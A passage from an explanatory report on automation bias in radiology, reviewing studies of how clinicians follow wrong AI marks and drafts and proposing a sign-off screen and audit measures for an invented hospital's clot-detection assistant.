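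Participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The number of overturned judgements was 19 out of 280 in each condition, but the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The comparison rests on few cases, and the researchers did not test it statistically. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a long worklist.

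The effect was smaller in a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, in which participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Answering first may have protected them, but the images and participants also differed from those in the other experiments.

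### Missing marks compared with false ones

The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so nobody should rank the effects by size.

| Study | Task | The AI's error | What the researchers counted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Grade mammograms | Wrong category | Correct ratings, compared with those given after right suggestions | 80% to 20% (inexperienced); 82% to 46% (very experienced) |
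| Taib and colleagues | Find breast cancer | No mark on a cancer | Cancers found, out of the 14 the AI missed | 71% unaided, 39% with AI |
| Taib and colleagues | Clear healthy scans | False mark | Scans cleared, out of the 14 wrongly marked | 21% unaided, 39% with AI |
| Kim and colleagues | Find aneurysms | False mark | "Certainly not present", out of 30 ratings per group | 63% to 23% (residents); 63% both times (neuroradiologists) |
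| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimate tumour cells | Prediction on the wrong side of 25% | Right answers that became wrong, out of all 560 assessments | 7% |

Only Taib and colleagues tested the same readers with both missing and false marks, and only the missing marks did harm in that study. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms. One plausible reason for a difference is that a false mark gives the radiologist a specific spot to check, while an unmarked cancer could be anywhere in the image.

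The total harm from each kind of error also depends on how often it occurs. Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for aneurysm software, and a prevalence of 2%. Among 10,000 patients, such software would correctly flag 182 of the 200 with an aneurysm, miss 18 and wrongly flag about 1,617. A radiologist would see about 90 false flags for every missed aneurysm, and only about 10% of flagged patients would have an aneurysm. (The paper gives 11.3%, which is the ratio of true flags to false ones.) An unneeded follow-up scan does far less harm than a missed aneurysm that later bursts, but a radiologist who readily accepts false flags could order many such scans.

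Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce missed cancers even if the software raises more false alarms, since readers can dismiss those. They also don't want the software to make more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Changing the threshold cannot achieve both, so vendors would need a more accurate algorithm.

### Why clinicians follow wrong output

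#### Less searching

Radiologists may miss an unmarked cancer because they search less when AI is there to help. When Taib's readers looked at cancers the software had missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 unaided. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot. On wrongly marked scans, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the false marks.)

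Pesapane overstates the eye-tracking data in writing that they "explained the mechanism" of the lost sensitivity. The rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while detection fell by almost half, and the averages don't show whether readers failed to look at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. Radiologists can also overlook something large and plainly visible. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a test in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

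There is better evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, spent 5.4 seconds on the suspicious region instead of 4.4, and were more accurate. Searching less of the breast is not harmful in itself, because it leaves more time for suspicious areas, but it becomes dangerous when the cancer lies where the software has marked nothing. A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, also found that marks changed how radiologists searched, and suggests that the changes differ between types of image.

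According to Hall, Taib's team found that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. The readers could not know which outputs were wrong, so they may have searched less on every scan without marks. Only six of those scans were free of cancer, which is too few to detect a small change in gaze.

#### Deference to the machine

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received identical incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels, which suggests that the problem lies in how people take advice in general. A second possible explanation is that people defer to a computer because they think it more objective than they are, but then the advice should have done less harm when it was labelled as human.

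Clinicians who change their minds after seeing AI output are not always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a mammogram's category after seeing AI output. Their answers were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and having another reason or no clear one. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, and a radiologist who becomes surer without looking again has no new evidence from the image.

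Clinicians may also act on an AI finding they doubt. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Better judgement about images would not prevent unneeded follow-up scans in these cases, because the radiologist has already judged the image correctly.

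#### Rational trust in a tool that is usually right

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable if the adviser is usually right. Dratsch's results fit this explanation well. If the percentages apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly. The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40, or 70%, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group scored about 71%, so copying would have made hardly any difference to their score.

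In Taib's test, the software gave a negative result on 20 of the 60 scans, and 14 of those 20 contained cancer. In the German screening programme described earlier, radiologists found cancer in only about one in several thousand scans that the software had tagged as normal. A reader who trusted negative results as much as would be sensible in a clinic would therefore have missed cancers in Taib's test.

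The same reasoning shows how AI can help overall even if readers find far fewer of the cancers it misses. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the software misses 100 of them. If Taib's figures applied, readers would find 71 of those 100 alone and 39 with AI, a loss of 32. Finding 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of less than four percentage points, would offset that loss. Pesapane contrasts Taib's result with a study from the following week, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists, and he attributes the difference to the person reading. A simpler explanation is that Taib's headline figure covers only cancers the software missed, while an overall detection rate also includes those it found.

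Trust in an AI tool is rational only if it matches the tool's reliability, which clinicians often don't know. Many of Kim's readers assumed that commercial software must have high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Rosbach's pathologists gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55 in the researchers' model). They gave it less weight when it was further from the truth than their own estimate, but they did not disregard it. So they could partly recognise bad advice, but not well enough to prevent the error.

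Rational trust seems to account for more of the evidence than the other two explanations. It may also lead to reduced searching, since someone who trusts the marks has less reason to look elsewhere. This makes the problem harder to fix, because radiologists who simply trusted the AI less would also miss some of the cancers it helps them find. They need to recognise the cases in which it is wrong.

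### What experience protects against

Experience gives fairly good protection against false findings. In Kim's study, AI led residents to give more credence to false aneurysms but did not have this effect on neuroradiologists. Five of the ten false marks were on normal vessel loops, which a specialist will have seen many times. In Dratsch's study, when the supposed AI suggested too high a category, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. But the studies included only three neuroradiologists and five very experienced mammogram readers, and those five still rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that, in a study of deliberately manipulated AI output, senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one case in six even when the software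 displayed an explanation.

Experience does not appear to protect radiologists from missing a cancer that the AI has not marked. Half of Taib's readers had been reading for 14 years or more, and the group still lost 32 points of sensitivity. The study had no novice group, so experience may have reduced the loss without preventing it. Experience plausibly helps less with unmarked cancers than with false marks, because knowledge of normal anatomy can help a radiologist reject a false mark but not assess a spot they never examine.

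In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese breast radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to good AI performance might overlook a change after a software update. Relying on AI could also weaken clinicians' own detection skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% before their centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. Each period lasted only three months, and the patients or other conditions may have changed between them.

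Training in AI may not be enough to make up for inexperience. The same review reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language-model advice with errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

Relying less on the AI is not always better. Rosbach and colleagues grouped pathologists into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Experienced pathologists who rely less on the AI will follow fewer wrong predictions, but they may also reject more correct ones.

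This suggests that the invented hospital should take different precautions for the two errors. A resident working alone at night is the person most likely to accept breathing blur as a clot because the assistant marked it, so a senior radiologist should check such findings before treatment starts if the patient can safely wait. Senior radiologists may also miss a small clot that the assistant has not marked, so the hospital should not rely on seniority to prevent that error.

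## Designing the display and the sign-off

The invented hospital can decide when and how the AI result appears on screen, and what the radiologist must do before a finding enters the report. These decisions matter because a radiologist's seniority alone will not protect the hospital from the assistant's errors.

### Hiding the result until the radiologist has answered

The software could hide its marks until the radiologist records a first answer. A radiologist who has already committed to an answer should be harder to mislead, but the evidence for this is weak.

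In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. For 60 of the mammograms (30%), the researchers shifted the AI's recommended BI-RADS category by one step without telling the radiologists, which produced 360 readings with wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, in 180 of these readings the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and they followed it in 65 (36.1%). In the other 180 they decided first, but still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 (33.9%).

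A gap of four readings is not evidence that answering before seeing the AI's result protected radiologists from its influence. The AI-first count may also include mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided. If so, the AI influenced them no less when they answered first.

Readers can be sceptical of an opinion because it comes from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either the AI or a person read each mammogram first, and a second reader then made the decision. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold and second readers did not correct enough of them.

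The AI result can also stay hidden until the radiologist finishes the report. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that compares the finished report with the image to flag anything the radiologist missed. Among 25,104 chest X-rays, it identified confirmed, clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1%, or about 25 patients. The radiologist reads the image completely independently, with very little interruption. But the referring doctor may act on the report before a correction arrives, so this design is poorly suited to urgent findings such as a clot in the lung.

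The radiologist should still record a first answer, because without one nobody can tell later whether the radiologist reached the final answer independently or took it from the AI. The hospital should therefore hide the AI's marks until the radiologist has recorded a first answer, but should not expect this to stop radiologists from deferring to the marks afterwards.

### Showing how confident the AI is

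A raw score is easy to misread as a probability. For example, a score of 87 on the Hologic scale corresponds to a 4% chance of cancer. The display can avoid this by giving a frequency instead, such as "about 3 in 4 flagged scans at this hospital show a clot". The radiologist still has to adjust that figure for the patient.

A clear estimate can still be wrong for a particular patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw AI risk estimates for breast cases, some of them misleading. On malignant cases, the misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of residents early in their training. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones.

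Another approach is to show how far the software's output can be trusted for each case. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such display, which researchers presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. The display sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and uncertain cases, for which it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

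Mean sensitivity was 61.7% when readers worked unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (the article's figure; Hall's summary gives 93%). The negative predictive value rose from 66.4% unaided to 71.1% with standard AI and 94.6% with the zones. Specificity, positive predictive value and overall discrimination did not differ significantly.

These are large gains, but they come from a conference presentation. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, calls for larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations. An unaided negative predictive value of 66.4% means that about a third of the mammograms the readers cleared contained cancer, so the test set must have held a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. Because the zones might behave differently in a clinic, the results so far justify testing such a display but not buying one.

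### Adding an explanation

Imaging software's output is most often explained with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced it. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps roughly halved the influence of wrong advice. With heatmaps, radiologists followed wrong advice in 32 of the 180 AI-first readings (17.8%) and gave up a correct answer in 31 of the 180 readings in which they had answered first (17.2%). The two least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 20.0% of AI-first readings with heatmaps, down from 41.7% without them.

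The study's design may have exaggerated the benefit of heatmaps. The session with heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the model's recommendation without changing the model itself. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original analysis, it may not have matched the altered category, which would have given the radiologists a clue that the recommendation was wrong. When real software makes a mistake, the same computation produces both the heatmap and the wrong answer, so the two will usually match.

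A heatmap can make a wrong result more convincing. Suppose the software mistakes breathing blur for a clot and the heatmap highlights the blurred artery. The radiologist looks there, sees a real dark patch and takes the highlighting as a second piece of evidence. But the heatmap only shows which part of the image the software relied on, and it would highlight the same place if the patch were a clot. The opposite error is worse, because when the software misses a clot, a heatmap with no bright area can make the radiologist think the software searched the scan thoroughly.

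According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers suggest that the remaining errors may have occurred because radiologists misinterpreted the pattern, gave the AI's confidence too much weight when the image was ambiguous, or relied on shortcuts when short of time. The sample was also small, and 30% of the advice was wrong, far more than a department would tolerate.

Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan found little benefit from explaining an AI's predictions in an earlier experiment with hospital clinicians. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% with explanations, not a statistically significant improvement.

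Radiologists need to know where the software has flagged a clot, so the mark should stay. The case for also showing a heatmap is weaker. Before adding one, the hospital could collect errors the software has made on the hospital's scans and check whether radiologists reject more of them with the heatmap than without it.

### Withholding results that are probably wrong

To avoid misleading clinicians with wrong output, the software could hide its least reliable results, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually assume that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

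The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness, together with test results and a chest X-ray. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians chose treatments for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw every AI prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The results below cover only the conditions for which predictions were hidden from the second group.

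| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but only by preventing unnecessary treatment. Clinicians still left conditions untreated about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. In these patients, missing a needed treatment can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

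A patient might have both heart failure and pneumonia, while the screen rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia. The clinician, thinking that heart failure explains the breathlessness, might then prescribe a diuretic but no antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for such errors. Clinicians may take the deferral to mean that the AI found no pneumonia, or the displayed diagnosis may come to mind more easily, so that they overlook the hidden one.

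Experience with ordinary software may lead clinicians to misread a deferral. When a detector leaves a scan unmarked, it has usually found nothing, so clinicians learn to treat the absence of a warning as mildly good news. A deferral looks much the same on the screen, but it means the system has left the judgement to the clinician.

Telling clinicians about the difference did not prevent the error. Everyone in the deferral group had to tick a box before continuing to confirm that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition. The rate of untreated conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more men, older clinicians and physicians, and the researchers did not statistically test the difference between the two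 groups.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Hospital software doesn't have those diagnoses, so it would hide some correct results and show some wrong ones. The experiment also involved choosing treatments based on written cases, which is different from searching a scan for a clot.

Radiologists using the RSNA display were also told to rely on their own judgment for some cases, yet their sensitivity rose. The two results may be compatible, because Bahl's readers had only one question to answer for each mammogram, so no other diagnosis on the screen could make the case seem settled. They also had the software's help on mammograms outside the uncertain zone, and the overall sensitivity doesn't show how well they did within it.

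The clot assistant checks for only one finding, so if it withheld a result without showing a message, the scan would look the same as one it had checked and not flagged. The screen therefore needs a separate state for scans without a result. "No AI result: the software has not assessed this scan for clots" is clearer than a blank panel or "the model defers to you", although no experiment has tested whether it would prevent omission errors.

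### Approving drafted text

A radiologist can accept, edit or reject a draft. Accepting is usually quickest, so the value of the sign-off depends on how many errors the radiologist notices before accepting.

AI-drafted reports vary greatly in quality. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-rays Debate*, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong says that across several models that draft chest X-ray reports, the share of acceptable drafts ranged from 28% to 67%, and the rate of hallucination (invented findings) from 5% to 55%. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and only slightly more of the radiologists' reports (73.3%).

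*GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* describes a hospital trial covering 23,960 X-rays, in which radiologists took 159.8 seconds per report with AI drafts and 189.2 seconds without. The time saved could come from less typing or from less checking, and reporting times alone don't show which.

#### How many errors survive review

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in draft reports to see how they affected the final reports. One qualified radiologist and two residents each read 20 chest CT scans, starting from a draft for half of them and from a standard template for a normal scan for the rest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, adding one to three errors in half of the cases. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with the drafts. The final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically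 significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers did not report how many planted errors survived, but their figures give a rough upper limit. An average of 0.27 significant errors per report comes to about eight across 30 reports. About 15 of those reports began with a flawed draft, so the drafts contained at least 15 planted errors, or around 30 if they averaged two each. At most about half of the planted errors, and more probably no more than a quarter, survived as significant errors. Minor errors could have survived uncounted. Three readers are too few for a reliable estimate, and several authors, including Rajpurkar, have ties to a company that makes radiology AI.

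The display in that study highlighted any text describing an abnormality, whether or not the description was true. This made false findings stand out, but a missed finding left an unhighlighted sentence such as "no consolidation or mass", so a radiologist who checked only the highlighted text would approve the omission.

Radiologists miss errors even when finding them is their only task. For *RadMatch (2026)*, a method for scoring the accuracy of reports, four radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2. If every logged error was a planted one, they missed between 16% and 40% of the planted errors on average. Some of the missed errors may have been harmless invented findings, since the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they did log to be clinically insignificant.

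In a separate proofreading test at University Hospital Cologne, the best radiologist found 94.7% of the errors and GPT-4 found 82.7%, according to Imaging Technology News' *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists Detecting Errors Radiology Reports*. Careful proofreading can evidently catch most errors, but it takes radiologists an average of 43 to 67 seconds per report, depending on their grade, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* Proofreading also can't detect a fluent, consistent sentence that doesn't match the scan.

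#### Results from a commercial drafting tool

*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports more favourable results for First Read, Aidoc's drafting tool. In an evaluation on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays when clinicians used the drafts. Yesil does not explain how the evaluators defined a discrepancy or chose the comparison group, so the figures are promising but hard to interpret. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays, which helps a company through the agency's review but does not authorise the product for sale.

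Good drafts can therefore reduce errors overall, even though some of their own errors reach the signed report. Limiting the draft to one sentence about one finding makes checking much easier at the invented hospital, because the radiologist has only one claim to compare with the scan. It also prevents the software from filling the rest of the report with normal findings that nobody has verified.

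### Liability and the pressure to agree

Radiologists' decisions at sign-off also depend on what they expect to happen if they are wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 mock jurors an invented malpractice case in which AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

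The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI result and again afterwards. The radiologist made the same mistake in both, but nearly 75% of jurors given the single-reading version found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the two-reading version.

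AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* relays the suggestion that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. This explanation fits the case poorly because the radiologist had overruled the machine. Jurors may instead give credit for visible effort. The study did not examine their reasons, and its participants read a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as when a radiologist overlooks a clot the AI did not mark.

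Even after two readings, more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist. In earlier work with the same case, the team found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who doubts a flag can avoid that risk by reporting a possible clot or recommending another test, but this exposes the patient to worry, radiation or unneeded treatment.

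A recorded first reading would show that the radiologist read the scan twice. It would also show a court exactly when the radiologist overruled a correct flag, so some may hesitate to create it. The jurors in the earlier work were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, which is a reason to store the software's local error rate with each result. The hospital can also make overruling the AI take no more work than accepting its answer, so that the screen does not add to the legal pressure.

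### A sign-off screen for the clot assistant

The following screen is an invented example that puts these choices together. No study has tested the whole combination.

1. **Opening the scan.** The screen shows the images and the referral but hides the marks and the draft. A line at the top gives the patient's age, the scan type and the contrast check.
2. **First answer.** The radiologist chooses "clot", "no clot" or "cannot tell". The system records the time and keeps this answer even if the radiologist later changes it.
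3. **AI result.** One of three messages appears: "Flagged: about 3 in 4 flagged scans here show a clot", "Not flagged: about 1 in 55 unflagged scans here shows a clot", or "No AI result: the software has not assessed this scan for clots". If there is a mark, the radiologist can now see it.
4. **Final answer.** If the first answer and the AI result agree, the radiologist confirms with one click. If they differ, the radiologist looks again, chooses a final answer and writes a one-line reason. If there is no AI result, the first answer stands unless the radiologist changes it.
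5. **Draft.** If the final answer is "clot" and the software has drafted a sentence, the sentence appears beside the report with the side and the artery left blank. The radiologist completes and inserts it, rewrites it, or discards it and dictates a new one.
6. **Signature.** The radiologist signs the report. A message to the referring doctor needs a separate approval.

The screen asks for a reason after any disagreement, including when the radiologist defers to the AI. If only overruling the AI required a reason, agreeing with it would be quicker. The reason is free text because a fixed menu can lose the information the hospital wants, as in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, where one of the three options was "other/unclear".

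Leaving the side and artery blank prevents the radiologist from approving a location without reading it. This adds a few seconds, and only on scans with a clot.

The hospital could keep a scan's place in the queue from revealing the AI result by hiding why the scan was moved up. Doctors also mark scans as urgent, so the AI result would not be the only possible reason. A radiologist who knows the department may still guess.

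#### What it costs in seconds

The estimate below uses the earlier 4,000 patients, of whom 15% have a clot, and software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It assumes the radiologist's first answer is always right, so the radiologist and the software disagree only on the software's 60 missed clots and 170 false flags.

| Step | Seconds each time | Number of scans | Average seconds per scan |
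|---|---|---|---|
| Record a first answer | 3 | 4,000 | 3 |
| Read the AI result and confirm | 5 | 4,000 | 5 |
| Look again and write a reason | 85 | 230 | 4.9 |
| Complete the drafted sentence | 10 | 540 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | About 14 |

The times are assumptions, though the 85 seconds has some basis. In the German screening programme, mammograms with an AI alert took about 70 seconds longer to read than those with neither an alert nor a normal tag, and typing a line might take another 15.

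Over 4,000 scans, the screen would take about 16 hours of radiologists' time, or 14 seconds a scan. That is about 2.5% of the 573 seconds that Acosta and colleagues measured for a chest CT report without AI. The added time depends mainly on the number of false flags. If specificity were 89%, the average for the triage devices in the FDA's clearance summaries, false flags would rise from 170 to 374 and the added time to about 19 seconds a scan.

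#### Signs that approval has become a reflex

Radiologists may get into the habit of clicking through any sign-off screen, however well it is designed. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, published by Radiology Business, describes an experiment that may show this habit forming. Five radiologists worked through 756 chest X-rays with draft reports from a single AI model. During the experiment, their reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3, and the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

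The radiologists used the same model throughout, so better drafts probably don't explain why they became more willing to approve them. They may have learned which wording was not worth correcting, or begun to check less. The researchers note that this greater willingness did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, so the trend is a reason for caution but does not show harm.

A department that measures only reading speed can also misjudge whether a tool helps. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study of four commercial tools that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

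The sign-off screen would record signs that a radiologist is not reading scans independently. Someone who records "no clot" two seconds after opening a scan, or chooses "cannot tell" on nearly every scan, is probably not reading them and is only entering an answer to unlock the AI result. Other signs are repeatedly giving the same one-word reason, such as "artefact", and accepting a flag without scrolling to the marked slice. A single instance could have an innocent explanation, such as the radiologist having already discussed the images with a colleague. If these signs appear week after week, the hospital should stop counting the radiologist's first answer as an independent reading.

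## Auditing reliance in routine use

A department can use the sign-off screen's log to detect when a radiologist clicks through without reading. To find out whether radiologists follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, the department has to compare the AI's and the radiologist's reports with what the patient actually had. Hospitals routinely record both reports but often never establish the true diagnosis, and collecting more log data does not make up for that.

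### Five years of AI flags in one hospital system

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software much like the invented hospital's clot assistant. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans of the lung arteries, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites of a large academic hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites switched the software on between August 2019 and July 2022. It moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heatmap. Other scans kept their place and were marked with a grey indicator. The alert usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so it worked more as a second opinion than as triage.

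For 53,880 scans, the researchers had both the AI result and the radiologist's diagnosis:

| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported none |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI did not flag it | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists agreed with 83.7% of the flags and 98.2% of the negative results. The study's headline figures, 84% and 97%, are averages across radiologists, so a radiologist who read seven scans counts as much as one who read a thousand.

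The researchers conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But much of the difference in agreement would exist even if radiologists never looked at the AI's results, because about nine scans in ten show no clot. A radiologist who reported "no clot" on every scan would agree with all of the negative results and none of the positive ones.

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They reported clots on 2–3% of unflagged scans throughout. After five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

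The average time from order to diagnosis hardly changed (3.6 hours before the software and 3.7 after), although the number of scans rose by 16%. Each radiologist's monthly average rose from 5.3 scans to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have improved the workflow. However, the number of radiologists signing these scans fell from 309 to 187, which would have raised the average even without AI.

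The abstract reports no change in patient mortality, but the study's table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% after the software was introduced, a difference of more than five standard errors. Deaths within a year were almost unchanged (11.7% before and 11.8% after). The patients had also changed. Emergency departments ordered 56% of the scans in the earlier period and 75% in the later one, which included the Covid-19 pandemic, so the 30-day rise is not evidence that the AI did harm.

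Mortality is too insensitive a measure of reliance. The study gives a death rate above 30% for untreated clots and below 10% for treated ones. If the AI led radiologists to miss one clot in ten, that would affect about one patient in 100 and raise overall mortality by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of the 30-day comparison is 0.15 percentage points, so a rise of that size could easily go undetected.

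### Learning or growing deference

The fall in rejected flags could mean that radiologists have stopped dismissing real clots, or that they have started accepting false flags and treating patients who have no clot. Suppose the software raises 100 flags a year, and radiologists reject 30 in the first year and 12 in the second. If 12 flags are false each year, the radiologists may have rejected those 12 and 18 real clots in the first year, then only the false flags in the second. If 30 are false each year, they may have rejected exactly those 30 in the first year, then accepted 18 false flags in the second. The logs would be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from them which had happened.

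Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give both explanations and add a third, that hospitals may encourage agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability. They cannot tell from their data which explanations hold, because they took the radiologists' diagnoses from the signed reports and had no independent check of whether those diagnoses were correct.

Repeat scans offer a partial check. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist and the AI had disagreed on the first scan for few of these patients. The published percentages imply that only the radiologist had found a clot in about 48 of them, and only the AI in about 26.

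| First scan | Both found a clot on the repeat scan | Only the radiologist did | Only the AI did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot (about 48 patients) | 7 | 15 | 0 | 26 |
| Only the AI found a clot (about 26 patients) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

The radiologists may have wrongly dismissed clots in the eight patients in the second row, whose cases would then be well worth reviewing. Alternatively, these patients may have developed new clots after the first scan. The radiologists seem to have raised false alarms for the 26 patients in the first row, but clots can dissolve within a month, especially with treatment. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of repeat scans.

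Repeat scans identify individual cases for review but do not show whether radiologists were learning or deferring. Doctors order these scans for patients they are worried about, who are not typical. The second reading also involves the same software, which may repeat its mistake.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

With a trustworthy diagnosis for each scan, a department can calculate two rates:

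over-reliance = wrong AI results that the radiologist followed ÷ all wrong AI results

under-reliance = correct AI results that the radiologist rejected ÷ all correct AI results

A clinician follows the AI by reporting a clot when it flags one and reporting none when its result is negative. As in the pathology experiment, dividing by all cases would make over-reliance look small.

The following month of logs is invented. The clot assistant analyses 400 scans, 60 of which show a clot, with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as before.

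| What the AI did | Scans | Radiologist followed it | Radiologist rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a clot | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Correctly left the scan unflagged | 323 | 315 | 8 |
| Missed a clot | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrongly flagged a scan | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 400 | 380 | 20 |

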